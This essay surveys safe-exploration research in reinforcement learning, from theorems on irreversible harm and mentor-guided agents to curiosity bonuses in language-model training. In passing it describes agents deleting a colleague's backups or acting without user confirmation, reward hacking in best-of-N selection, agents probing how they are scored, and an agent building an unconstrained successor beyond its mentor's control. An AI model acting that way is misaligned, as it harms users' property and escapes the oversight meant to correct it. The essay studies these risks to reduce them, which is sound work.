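Most reinforcement-learning theory avoids the problem by assuming ergodicity, here meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, put this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually" and note that it lets exploration algorithms simply favour states they have rarely visited. Most physical systems would break before such an algorithm had explored much. A robot helicopter, for example, can't recover by itself from a crash.

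A simulator that resets satisfies the assumption in practice, because each new episode lets the agent reach everything it could reach before. But training in a simulator may not be enough. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that the simulator may not reflect all the intricacies of the physical world.

Without resets or some other source of knowledge, no algorithm can be safe in every environment. In Kosoy's example, one action gives a reward of 1 every time, while another traps the agent in a state where the reward is always 0. A second environment swaps the two actions. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it can't escape the zero-reward state.

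Theorists can still prove that an agent does well if they judge it only from its current position, as Strehl and Littman did. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that this standard counts an agent stuck in the bad state as successful, because every action there is equally good. Asymptotic optimality is lenient in the same way. Researchers already knew that agents designed to match the best policy from the start in ergodic environments fall into traps in other environments. Cohen and Hutter's result is more striking because it applies even to agents judged by the lenient standard.

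Resets can also change which action is best. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, with a 1% risk of wrecking the robot on each trip. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, so the direct route is better if every trip starts with a new robot. But a robot that is never replaced and always takes the direct route earns an average of only 8,910 points before it is wrecked. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

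### From harm to the agent to harm to others

The theorem's proof works for any event, such as the agent breaking a vase or flooding a building. If the agent keeps getting recognizable opportunities to cause the event, it will do so with probability 1.

A penalty in the task reward doesn't change this. No matter how often the agent has lost points for breaking vases, there is a computable world in which breaking the next one leads to heaven. The penalty can make the agent break vases less often, but an asymptotically optimal agent with an endless supply of vases must keep breaking them.

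The weak point of this argument is the other possibility, that the event becomes inaccessible. This usually suggests that something has gone badly wrong when the event is the agent's own destruction, but it may be what people want when the event is harm to others. For example, someone could lock the vase in a cupboard or shut the agent down.

The agent may also destroy itself before it harms anyone else. Suppose each round of exploration has a 1% chance of destroying the agent and a 0.1% chance of flooding the building, and both can't happen in the same round. The chance that the flood comes first is then 1 in 11. The theorem shows that the agent will eventually cause any harm that stays within its reach, but not that it will do so before it breaks down or a person intervenes.

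### Can a sensible agent just stop exploring?

The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, the ideal reward seeker, because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. It maximizes expected reward according to its beliefs, so it can decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and Hutter call this reasonable behaviour. The computer engineer Wei Dai asked why they then called for more research on the "parenting" of artificial agents instead of recommending that asymptotic optimality be replaced with Bayes-optimality, AIXI's standard.

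Cohen and Hutter give an example of how such an agent stops exploring. A safe action always gives a reward of ½. A second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns a 50% probability to that time never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent sticks to the safe action and never finds out if the second action starts giving a reward at step 150.

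Cohen replied to Dai that the simplest version of parenting already involves a Bayes-optimal agent. Such an agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but it isn't guaranteed to get the balance right. How much it explores depends on its prior, and almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, had proved a result that supports this reply. They take any computable policy, such as one that avoids vases or one that smashes them, and construct a prior that gives a high probability to a world that looks normal while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once it departs. The agent therefore keeps following the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. While it follows the policy, it never gets evidence that departing is safe.

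*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as a remedy for AIXI's lack of exploration. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks a possible world at random according to its beliefs and acts as if that world were real. But Cohen and Hutter say this is one of the exploration methods that will get an agent destroyed or incapacitated.

A small experiment shows how much the prior can matter. Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, gave agents a choice between two slot machines. In risky worlds, the machine that gave rewards more often also sometimes took away 1,000 points. 99% of worlds were risky. A Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4% when its prior matched this percentage, and 65% when its prior put only a 1% probability on risky worlds.

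An agent that prepared for the worse of the two kinds of world also had a rate of 4%, and it didn't need to know how common risky worlds were. But when 99% of worlds were safe, its caution led to a median loss of 39.6 points relative to the best policy, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Dai is right that the theorem doesn't apply to a Bayes-optimal agent, but that agent's safety depends on someone giving it a suitable prior.

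### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter compare the problem to raising a child. Parents arrange a child's surroundings so that most mistakes are recoverable, until the child can judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try. Cohen and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor explore for it. The mentor can be a person or another agent that people trust, and doesn't have to be an expert.

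At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its beliefs. It starts with finite uncertainty about the environment and the mentor, so it can learn only a finite amount.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the probability that Mentee hands control to the mentor goes to zero and that, in the long run, Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's. The proof assumes that Mentee's initial beliefs include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that its effective planning horizon stays bounded.

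They tested Mentee in a 10 by 10 grid where each trap gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

The guarantee makes only Mentee's exploration safe. Cohen and Hutter warn that the agent may still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalizes badly. This is a serious gap for side effects, because a mentor who always walks around a vase never shows Mentee what happens when a robot hits it, and Mentee may later take a shortcut through it. Plaut and colleagues add that the guarantee compares Mentee with the mentor only from Mentee's current position. It can therefore hold even after Mentee has fallen into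 a trap, since the mentor could do no better from there.

### Later guarantees

Kosoy's 2019 agent already met a stricter standard, which compares it with the best policy from the start. The proof requires an advisor who takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, and it covers only a finite number of states and hypotheses.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define catastrophe as any irreparable harm, so their results also cover harm to others. They prove that, in general, an agent must either ask for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor's and its rate of asking for help can both go to zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend this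 to earning reward in environments with infinitely many states and no resets, and compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place.

Both results assume that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Whether that holds depends on how the agent measures similarity. If the features it uses omit the vase, a clear path and a path with a vase on it look identical to it, although the mentor would act differently on each.

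An agent can also treat an event as dangerous because it has never happened before. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers its most probable world models and plans for the worst of them. If it is pessimistic enough, with high probability it never causes an unprecedented event from a chosen class. The designers don't have to list the harmful events, but the agent requires an impractical amount of computation.

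*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the idea. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward of −L is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. If L is 999, a 0.2% probability of receiving −L forever is enough to make the mentor take over.

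Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent never causes a given event before a mentor does, provided that L is large enough. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that can detect the event. The agent can therefore leave a vase alone without ever learning that vases break. For the same reason, it also avoids harmless new actions and can't achieve anything that requires going beyond what its mentors have done. No computer can run the ideal version of the agent. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which the mentor may be unable to stop.

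## Exploring under a safety constraint: ActSafe

An agent that avoids everything new, like the one with golden handcuffs, never learns which new actions are harmless. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that explores, but only with plans that would keep harm within a set limit even if its model were wrong in the worst plausible way. The paper's experiments are the best existing evidence that knowledge gained by exploring can reduce harm.

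The method needs a cost signal to mark outcomes as harmful. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed such signals as the standard way to study safe exploration. They also built Safety Gym, a set of simulated rooms where a robot does a task among hazard zones, fragile vases and moving objects. By default, the cost is 1 on any step when the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost per episode at or below a limit, d.

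A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward instead. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out in advance which penalty gives the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A fixed penalty also does not limit the harm the agent does during training.

### Why an uncertainty bonus leads to danger

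A careful agent collects little data on dangerous states, so its model stays uncertain about them. A bonus for uncertainty then draws the agent towards those states. In *SAMBA*, Cowen-Rivers, Moens and colleagues (2020) mapped such a bonus for a simulated pendulum and for a cart carrying a double pendulum, and found that it was highest mostly in the unsafe regions.

Their own agent, SAMBA, earns a bonus that is large only near data it already has, and a constraint limits the average cost of its worst outcomes. They compared it with two agents that used the same kind of model without this bonus. These were the total safety costs during training:

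| Agent | Pendulum | Cart with double pendulum | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 40 | 97 | 490 |
| Constraint only | 20 | 62 | 370 |
| SAMBA | 10 | 54 | 230 |

The bonus seems to have helped with the pendulum and the arm. On the cart, SAMBA's lower cost may only reflect less training, since it used about 5,000 samples and the agent with a constraint but no bonus used about 6,000. Even on the pendulum, SAMBA's final policy spent about 1,500 of 10,000 test steps in the unsafe region.

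### One uncertainty estimate, used twice

ActSafe builds on OPAX, an agent that explores for information without any constraint. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, designed OPAX to learn what happens in every state it can reach. For each action, its model predicts the next state and gives an error bar, σⱼ, for each number j that describes that state. The bonus for one step is

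Σⱼ log(1 + σⱼ²/σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the random noise. Half the sum of these bonuses is an upper limit on the information an episode can provide. For one family of models, Gaussian processes, Sukhija and colleagues proved that the agent's uncertainty shrinks to zero. The states it learns about include every harmful one within its reach, and nothing stops it from causing the harm to get the data.

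ActSafe keeps the model and a similar bonus and adds the cost limit. It repeats four steps:

1. It fits the model to all the data so far. Any rule for how the world works that stays within a set number of error bars of the model's predictions counts as plausible.
2. For each candidate policy, it finds the highest expected cost under any plausible rule. It allows the policy only if that cost is at most d.
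3. Among the allowed policies, it picks the one that should pass through the most uncertain states.
4. It follows that policy for an episode and adds the results to its data.

After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe starts maximizing the task reward under the same constraint.

For example, a robot starts braking 2 metres from a vase. Its stopping distance is c times the square of its speed. The true value of c is 0.6, but the robot's data show only that c is between 0.2 and 0.8. Hitting the vase counts as 1 against a safety limit of 0, so the robot must not hit it. The robot's top speed is 3 metres per second. Its stopping distance is less certain at higher speeds, so the exploration bonus favours the highest speed the robot is allowed to choose.

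| Rule | Speed chosen (m/s) | Real stopping distance (m) | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint, like OPAX | 3.00 | 5.4 | Broken |
| Constraint using the best estimate, c = 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.4 | Broken |
| Constraint using the worst case, c = 0.8 | 1.58 | 1.5 | Intact |
| Worst case after one test, c = 0.65 | 1.75 | 1.8 | Intact |

The last row gives the results if the test at 1.58 metres per second narrows c to between 0.55 and 0.65. The narrower range makes more speeds provably safe. It also implies that the robot would need at least 4.95 metres to stop from top speed, so the model can now predict a breakage that the robot has never caused.

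### What the guarantee assumes

As and colleagues proved that, with high probability, ActSafe's expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. After enough episodes, its policy is also nearly as good as the best one it can reach by enlarging the safe set step by step. The guarantee doesn't cover any better policy that can't be reached this way.

The proof requires a calibrated model, meaning one whose error bars contain the true values, and at least one policy that is safe from the start, which could come from a simulator or from demonstrations. The environment and the cost must also respond smoothly to small changes in the agent's actions. Vases fit this assumption badly because a slightly harder bump can shatter one, and because Safety Gym's default cost jumps from 0 to 1.

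The number of episodes in the proof is also impractically large. It grows with the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64.

The limit d applies to the average cost, so if breaking a vase has a cost of 1 and d is 0.01, a policy that breaks the vase in one episode out of a hundred still meets the limit.

### The pendulum

In the cleanest test, As and colleagues had an agent learn to swing up a simulated pendulum. Any speed above 6 radians per second raised the cost, and the limit on the cost was zero. ActSafe explored for ten episodes without task reward, then used its model to plan the swing. They compared it with OPAX and with a variant of ActSafe that checked the cost using only the model's best estimate.

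ActSafe stayed within the speed limit while exploring, but OPAX and the version of ActSafe without pessimism both broke it. ActSafe and OPAX each covered the range of positions and speeds well. Because the version without pessimism had the same bonus and the same cost signal, the comparison shows that pessimism kept ActSafe within the limit. ActSafe's caution also led to a lower score on the swing-up task than either alternative achieved.

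### From camera images

For tasks with camera images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of world models, and their disagreement serves as σ, much as in Plan2Explore. Searching for the worst plausible model would be too slow, so the agent adds a multiple of its uncertainty to the predicted cost instead:

pessimistic cost = c(s, a) + λ‖σ(s, a)‖.

Training lasted 5 million steps in total, with a cost limit of 25 for each 1,000-step episode. Because a network with random starting weights can't predict what is safe, As and colleagues gave every agent 200,000 warm-up steps during which the limit did not apply.

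On three Safety Gym tasks, ActSafe violated the cost limit much less than the three other methods tested. Its final reward was slightly below that of LAMBDA, an earlier agent with a world model, which incurred much higher costs. The reduction in violations is substantial, but the limit of 25 per episode is generous. An agent that reached the limit in each of the 4,800 episodes after the warm-up would accumulate 120,000 units of cost without violating it.

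An earlier agent, CERL, helps separate the effects of caution and curiosity because it has pessimism similar to ActSafe's but no exploration bonus. In *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, As, Krause and Sukhija (2024) report that CERL stayed within the safety limit throughout training, while LAMBDA and another standard method took about 1.5 million steps to get within it. They acknowledge that the assumptions behind a formal guarantee are hard to meet in practice, and that many applications need a limit in every state instead of on average.

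CERL's results suggest that the low costs on these tasks do not come from the bonus. The bonus mainly helps a cautious agent find rewards. When As and colleagues made the rewards sparse, ActSafe did far better on all three tasks than an agent that sought only the task reward, and it exceeded the cost limit only once.

The constraint can even speed up learning. When the task was to swing up a pole on a cart, ActSafe learned enough from a million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. OPAX spent part of its time in unsafe states that didn't help with the task. In another test, a simulated humanoid walked through a field of poles, with a cost of 1 for hitting a pole or falling. ActSafe had far fewer violations than OPAX and earned a competitive reward.

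In another experiment, As and colleagues trained an agent in one simulation for 300,000 steps, then changed the robot's motors and the floor's damping. The agent did not always stay safe after the change without pessimism and an optimizer that keeps each policy update away from the safety limit.

### Starting from a safe policy

ActSafe's first phase ignores the task, so the agent may perform it very badly while exploring. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this as wasteful and proposes SOOPER, an agent that explores while doing the task. SOOPER starts with a safe policy prior, a cautious but mediocre policy from a simulator or recorded data.

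Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost it has already incurred to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior. If the total is below the limit, it takes the action. Otherwise it follows the prior. For example, if the limit is 10 and the agent has incurred a cost of 4, it may take an action with a pessimistic future cost of 5, since the total is 9, but not one with a future cost of 7.

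The new policy can try dangerous behaviour inside the world model without causing harm. A simulated run ends when the prior would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would get from there. This teaches the agent to avoid such situations whenever it can safely get more reward. The reward also includes a bonus for model uncertainty, so a single objective covers both the task and exploration.

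Wendl and colleagues proved that SOOPER stays within the limit in every episode with high probability, and that its average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks to zero. The proof requires a very safe prior, one whose expected cost from every state is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

In five simulated tasks, SOOPER satisfied the constraint throughout training. The researchers also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The safety constraint weighted each collision by the car's kinetic energy, so hitting a tyre at twice the speed counted four times as much. Over five runs, the car ended up earning about twice the prior's reward and stayed within the limit throughout. This is better evidence than a simulation could give, though the course was small and the designers knew in advance what the car might hit. Learning without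 resets, which matters most for irreversible harm, is still an open problem for the method.

### A vase that costs nothing

In all these experiments, the researchers decided beforehand what counted as harm. For example, Safety Gym's easier constrained navigation task has one vase, and hitting it doesn't count as a safety violation. The harder version has more vases, and hitting them does count. A robot that hit the vase in every episode of the easier task would still get a perfect safety score if it stayed out of the hazard zones.

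The same thing happens in the braking example if the cost signal omits the vase. Every speed then has a worst-case cost of zero, so the pessimistic robot chooses 3 metres per second, as the unconstrained one does. The bonus rewards the robot for uncertainty about the vase, but the constraint does not rule out any speed, because no plausible outcome for the vase has a cost.

The shortcut for camera images is a partial exception because it adds the model's uncertainty to the cost. An unfamiliar vase can therefore use up some of the robot's allowance even if nobody has listed breaking it as a harm. But once the model predicts with confidence that the vase will break, the extra cost disappears and the robot is free to break it.

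### Harms nobody has listed

One proposal would make the cost signal more general by penalizing anything irreversible. Ray and colleagues consider such a strict rule flawed because it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, a robot carpenter couldn't saw a plank. Relative reachability, the penalty for lost options, is less strict, but it works only if the agent's features include the vase and the agent knows what it can undo. It would also miss harms that leave no lasting trace, such as frightening someone.

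Another option is to learn the cost signal from people's judgements. Ray and colleagues expect such a signal to transfer between tasks better than a learned reward would, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. They also discuss the objection that designers using constraints still have to specify what people want, only in the cost instead of the reward. Learning from people reduces the work of listing harms, but the examples still have to include vases, or something similar enough for the model to generalize.

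The agent could also ask a person before acting, as in the mentor approach. This assumes that the person notices the vase, cares about it and answers before the robot moves. The agent also needs a way to decide when to ask. Model uncertainty could prompt a question about an unfamiliar vase, but not about one that the model confidently predicts will break. To catch the second case, the person would have to check the model's predictions for every plan, or at least for every plan that changes something in the room.

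## Curiosity bonuses in language models

A language model has already learned from many descriptions of side effects, such as broken vases and deleted files, before reinforcement learning begins, whereas a robot that learns only from its own data has not. Developers now add exploration bonuses when training language models with reinforcement learning too, but mostly to keep the models trying varied answers to math and programming problems.

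*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model training in standard reinforcement-learning terms. The policy is the language model. The state is the question plus the text written so far. Each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one, and the next state is just the old state with that token at the end. The reward usually comes once, after the whole answer, and may depend only on whether the final number is right.

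A classic curiosity bonus rewards errors in a forward model's predictions. For a language model, this bonus would always be zero because the forward model would predict every next state perfectly. Researchers therefore reward unusual answers. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists bonuses for uncertainty about the next token, rare final answers, text that random network distillation marks as unfamiliar, and answers that differ in meaning from earlier ones.

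### A bonus for surprising answers

In *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration), Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried counting similar answers, but this didn't work well because most answers fell into the same few groups. They then used two bonuses that don't need counts.

One bonus measures how surprising the model's answer is to the model itself. For a question q and an answer with tokens o₁ to o_T, it is the average negative log-probability of the tokens:

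B = −(1/T) Σₜ log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

A model could collect this bonus by writing nonsense, so Dai and colleagues cap it relative to the task reward, r:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap, and ω shrinks during training. As an example, let a correct answer earn 1 and a wrong one −1, with α and ω at 1 and κ at 2:

| Answer | Surprise, B | Bonus | Total reward |
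|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, familiar | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Correct, unusual | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, confident | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Wrong, hesitant | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The bonus favours unusual correct answers and leaves confident mistakes with the lowest total reward. With these settings, the cap also prevents a wrong answer from earning a positive total.

For the other bonus, Dai and colleagues attach K small output layers, or heads, to one shared model and train each on a different random part of the data. Each head estimates the reward that a partly written answer will eventually earn, and the bonus is the standard deviation of these estimates, with a similar cap. Plan2Explore also rewards disagreement, but its networks predict the next observation, while these heads predict only reward. Their estimates may differ for any unfamiliar text at first, but they converge once the heads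 have learned the reward, whether or not the model has learned anything about side effects.

Dai and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. With GRPO, a common training algorithm, the surprise bonus raised average accuracy from 48.2% to 50.6%. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the model solved 48.5% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, up from 41.9% without the bonus. With PPO, another algorithm, four value heads raised average accuracy from 46.5% to 48.5%, while two heads made almost no difference.

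These modest gains are for one small model and depend on the bonus schedule. When the researchers kept the surprise bonus at full strength throughout training, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as without a bonus.

Under ordinary GRPO, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The surprise bonus also kept it less confident in the wrong ones, so low confidence remained a useful warning of a mistake, which could help an overseer.

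### Varied answers and their consequences

Neither bonus requires the model to predict how anything outside the text will respond. Suppose an agent is asked to free disk space, and the task reward depends only on whether the space is freed. The agent usually compresses old logs but once deletes a colleague's backups, and both commands receive the task reward. If the deletion is the more surprising text, it receives 1.5 with the numbers from the example above, compared with 1.1 for compressing the logs. Its bonus would be the same if the backups folder had been empty.

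*ExTra* (2026) gives a novelty bonus only to correct answers, so that training doesn't encourage varied failures. This is sensible in mathematics, where a correct answer does no harm. It wouldn't protect the backups, because deleting them counts as a success under the task reward. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies random network distillation to the language model's own hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. That could reward a wider range of differences between answers, but the bonus still doesn't depend on what a command does.

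### Unfamiliarity as a penalty

*From Curiosity to Caution* reverses the sign of this kind of bonus to address reward hacking in best-of-N selection. In this method, a language model writes N answers to a question, a separate reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Accuracy improves at first as N grows, but with hundreds of answers it falls because of a form of reward hacking in which some answers score highly by exploiting errors in the reward model.

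The remedy uses a predictor P and a fixed target T, as in random network distillation, but the target is a middle layer of the reward model instead of a random network. The predictor learns to match that layer on ordinary answers, then stops training. Each new answer y to a question x gets the score

r̂(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

where r̂ is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty for unfamiliar answers.

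The researchers trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics and on general reasoning. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy for any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Selection method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
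| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, the best method was to pick the most familiar answer without using the reward model's score, which suggests that the reward model scored answers poorly there. In a separate comparison on GSM8K with λ at 0.8 and N = 512, accuracy was 81.0% with the reward model's features as the target and 74.9% with a random target.

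An overseer could use this penalty to block a language model's proposed command before it runs, because the command exists before the action does, unlike an image of the action's result. But the penalty measures only how unusual the command is, so a routine deletion command would get a low penalty even if the files were valuable.

### The case for investigation

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object to calling such methods curious. Schmidhuber is one of the coauthors. They argue that today's language-model agents explore by sampling varied outputs from a fixed model, and that Curiosity-Driven Exploration has the wrong prediction target, since it measures the model's surprise at its own text. They would reserve the word for an agent that meets four conditions:

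- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
- It chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn from them.
- It keeps the improvement after the text of the episode is gone.

An agent that also chooses its own questions would meet a fifth condition, for open-ended curiosity.

The paper contains no experiment, but it proposes tests. For example, researchers could offer an agent two actions that are about equally useful for the task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. The preference should disappear when they remove the curiosity signal.

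A language model's predictions already improve as observations accumulate in its context, the text it can currently process. Amayuelas and colleagues accept this, but argue that the agent does not choose actions to improve those predictions, and that the improvement lasts only as long as the context.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, studied whether a designer could directly reward improvement in prediction. Even with an ideal predictor, a reward for surprise brings back the noisy-TV problem. They also proved that no reward built from a finite number of the predictor's probabilities matches information gain in every environment. One of their rewards approaches information gain over long sequences when an action's result doesn't depend on the current state. That condition fits an agent choosing among separate experiments,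 but not one in a room where a broken vase changes what can happen next.

There is also evidence that agents don't use everything they find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in agents' working environments. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, over 90% of runs displayed a note that a command would return the full solution, but agents used the command in fewer than 7% of runs. An agent might reasonably avoid a planted solution because using it looks like cheating, so these figures may overstate the lack of curiosity. But more reasoning raised one model's use of the solutions on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37% of runs, which suggests that many agents had overlooked the solutions'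 relevance.

Investigation would help the agent foresee harm more than varied sampling would, because the agent would have to predict what its commands do. It could also lead the agent to cause some harms. If nobody has told the agent whether the backups can be restored, deleting them would be an informative experiment. None of the five conditions rules out such an experiment, though Amayuelas and colleagues say in closing that curiosity should stay aligned with human interests.

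### Rewards for learning how an environment responds

Some agents already get rewards closer to what Amayuelas and colleagues want. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents in an unfamiliar text-based world and rewarded them for the share of a checklist they discovered, with items such as places, objects and possible actions. Training on task reward alone reduced one model's average share from 28.5% to 18.8%, which supports the idea that a task reward narrows what an agent learns.

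Ye and colleagues then mixed in one exploration run for every five task runs. Average task success rose from 73.9% to 77.2%, and to 79.5% when the agent explored before each task and put a written summary of its findings in its context. The agent can therefore use what it learned by exploring, and an overseer can read the summary. But the summary will reliably cover fragile objects only if the checklist includes them.

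*Learning to Explore* (2026) rewards agents for probing an environment before they commit to a plan, but only when the information they gain is relevant to the task. This avoids wasted effort, but it almost by definition excludes side effects. *ScreenExplorer* (2025) is closer to classic curiosity. It trains an agent to operate a computer screen, using a world model to support curiosity and a reward for large changes on the screen. As with RIDE, the rewarded change could be harmless, such as opening a menu, or harmful, such as deleting a folder.

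A designer can also reward accurate predictions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewards a model when its forecast of the next state is close in meaning to what happened. Without any task reward, this raised scores on two agent benchmarks by 19.6 and 6.9 points over the base model. Rewarding accurate forecasts gives an agent no reason to cause surprising damage, but it can't teach the agent about kinds of damage that are missing from its data.

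Training on environment prediction can also affect how an agent acts. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts the result of a command in its written reasoning, then revises its plan before running anything. After training, 78.3% of its written predictions on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were correct, up from 69.9%. Both the policy and a human reader can use these predictions, but more than a fifth were still wrong, and the accuracy figures cover only the steps where the model wrote one.

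### Foresight from pretraining

Language models can predict many consequences of actions even without a bonus, because they have already been trained to predict vast amounts of text. Later training can weaken this ability. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained models on records of commands and the terminal's responses. Models trained to imitate only the commands became worse at predicting the responses, while those trained to predict both kept the ability without a bonus or extra data.

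Agents don't always apply what they know. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with time-travel puzzles in which an agent can read records and then go back to change one event, but anything it has read becomes fixed. In 30 of the puzzles, the best plan leaves a particular record unread. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read that record in 56% of runs and succeeded in 67%, compared with 91% for the best plan. When every record came with a note saying that reading it can make some changes impossible, the model read the harmful record in only 1% of runs. The note didn't say which record to avoid, so the model was able to work that out, but without the note it usually hadn't.

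Language-model agents behaved similarly in the box-pushing room from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, agents that reflected only on their task reward dismissed the safe detour. Agents that also received a simple danger warning worked out which pushes were hazardous and took the detour. They did not need a novelty bonus to learn from this safety signal.

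### Counting unwanted actions

No published study appears to have counted harmful actions by language-model agents with and without an exploration bonus. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in a security evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how they were scored. No exploration bonus is known to have caused this.

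The tools to test how a curiosity bonus affects a language model's side effects already exist. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) introduces a simulated office where every tool is labelled by its effect, such as reading, writing or making a change that can't be undone. A program replays the agent's actions and counts violations, so no person has to judge them. In one test, a small language model deleted items or sent messages 94 times without the user's confirmation. Researchers could train copies of such a model with and without a curiosity bonus and compare their violation counts.

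They would need to do this in a simulation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that an agent exploring on a live website could repeat an irreversible action thousands of times overnight. It recommends using a copy of the site or a mode where commands have no real effect. If the copy shows what each deletion would have destroyed, the agent can learn the consequences without harming anyone's files.
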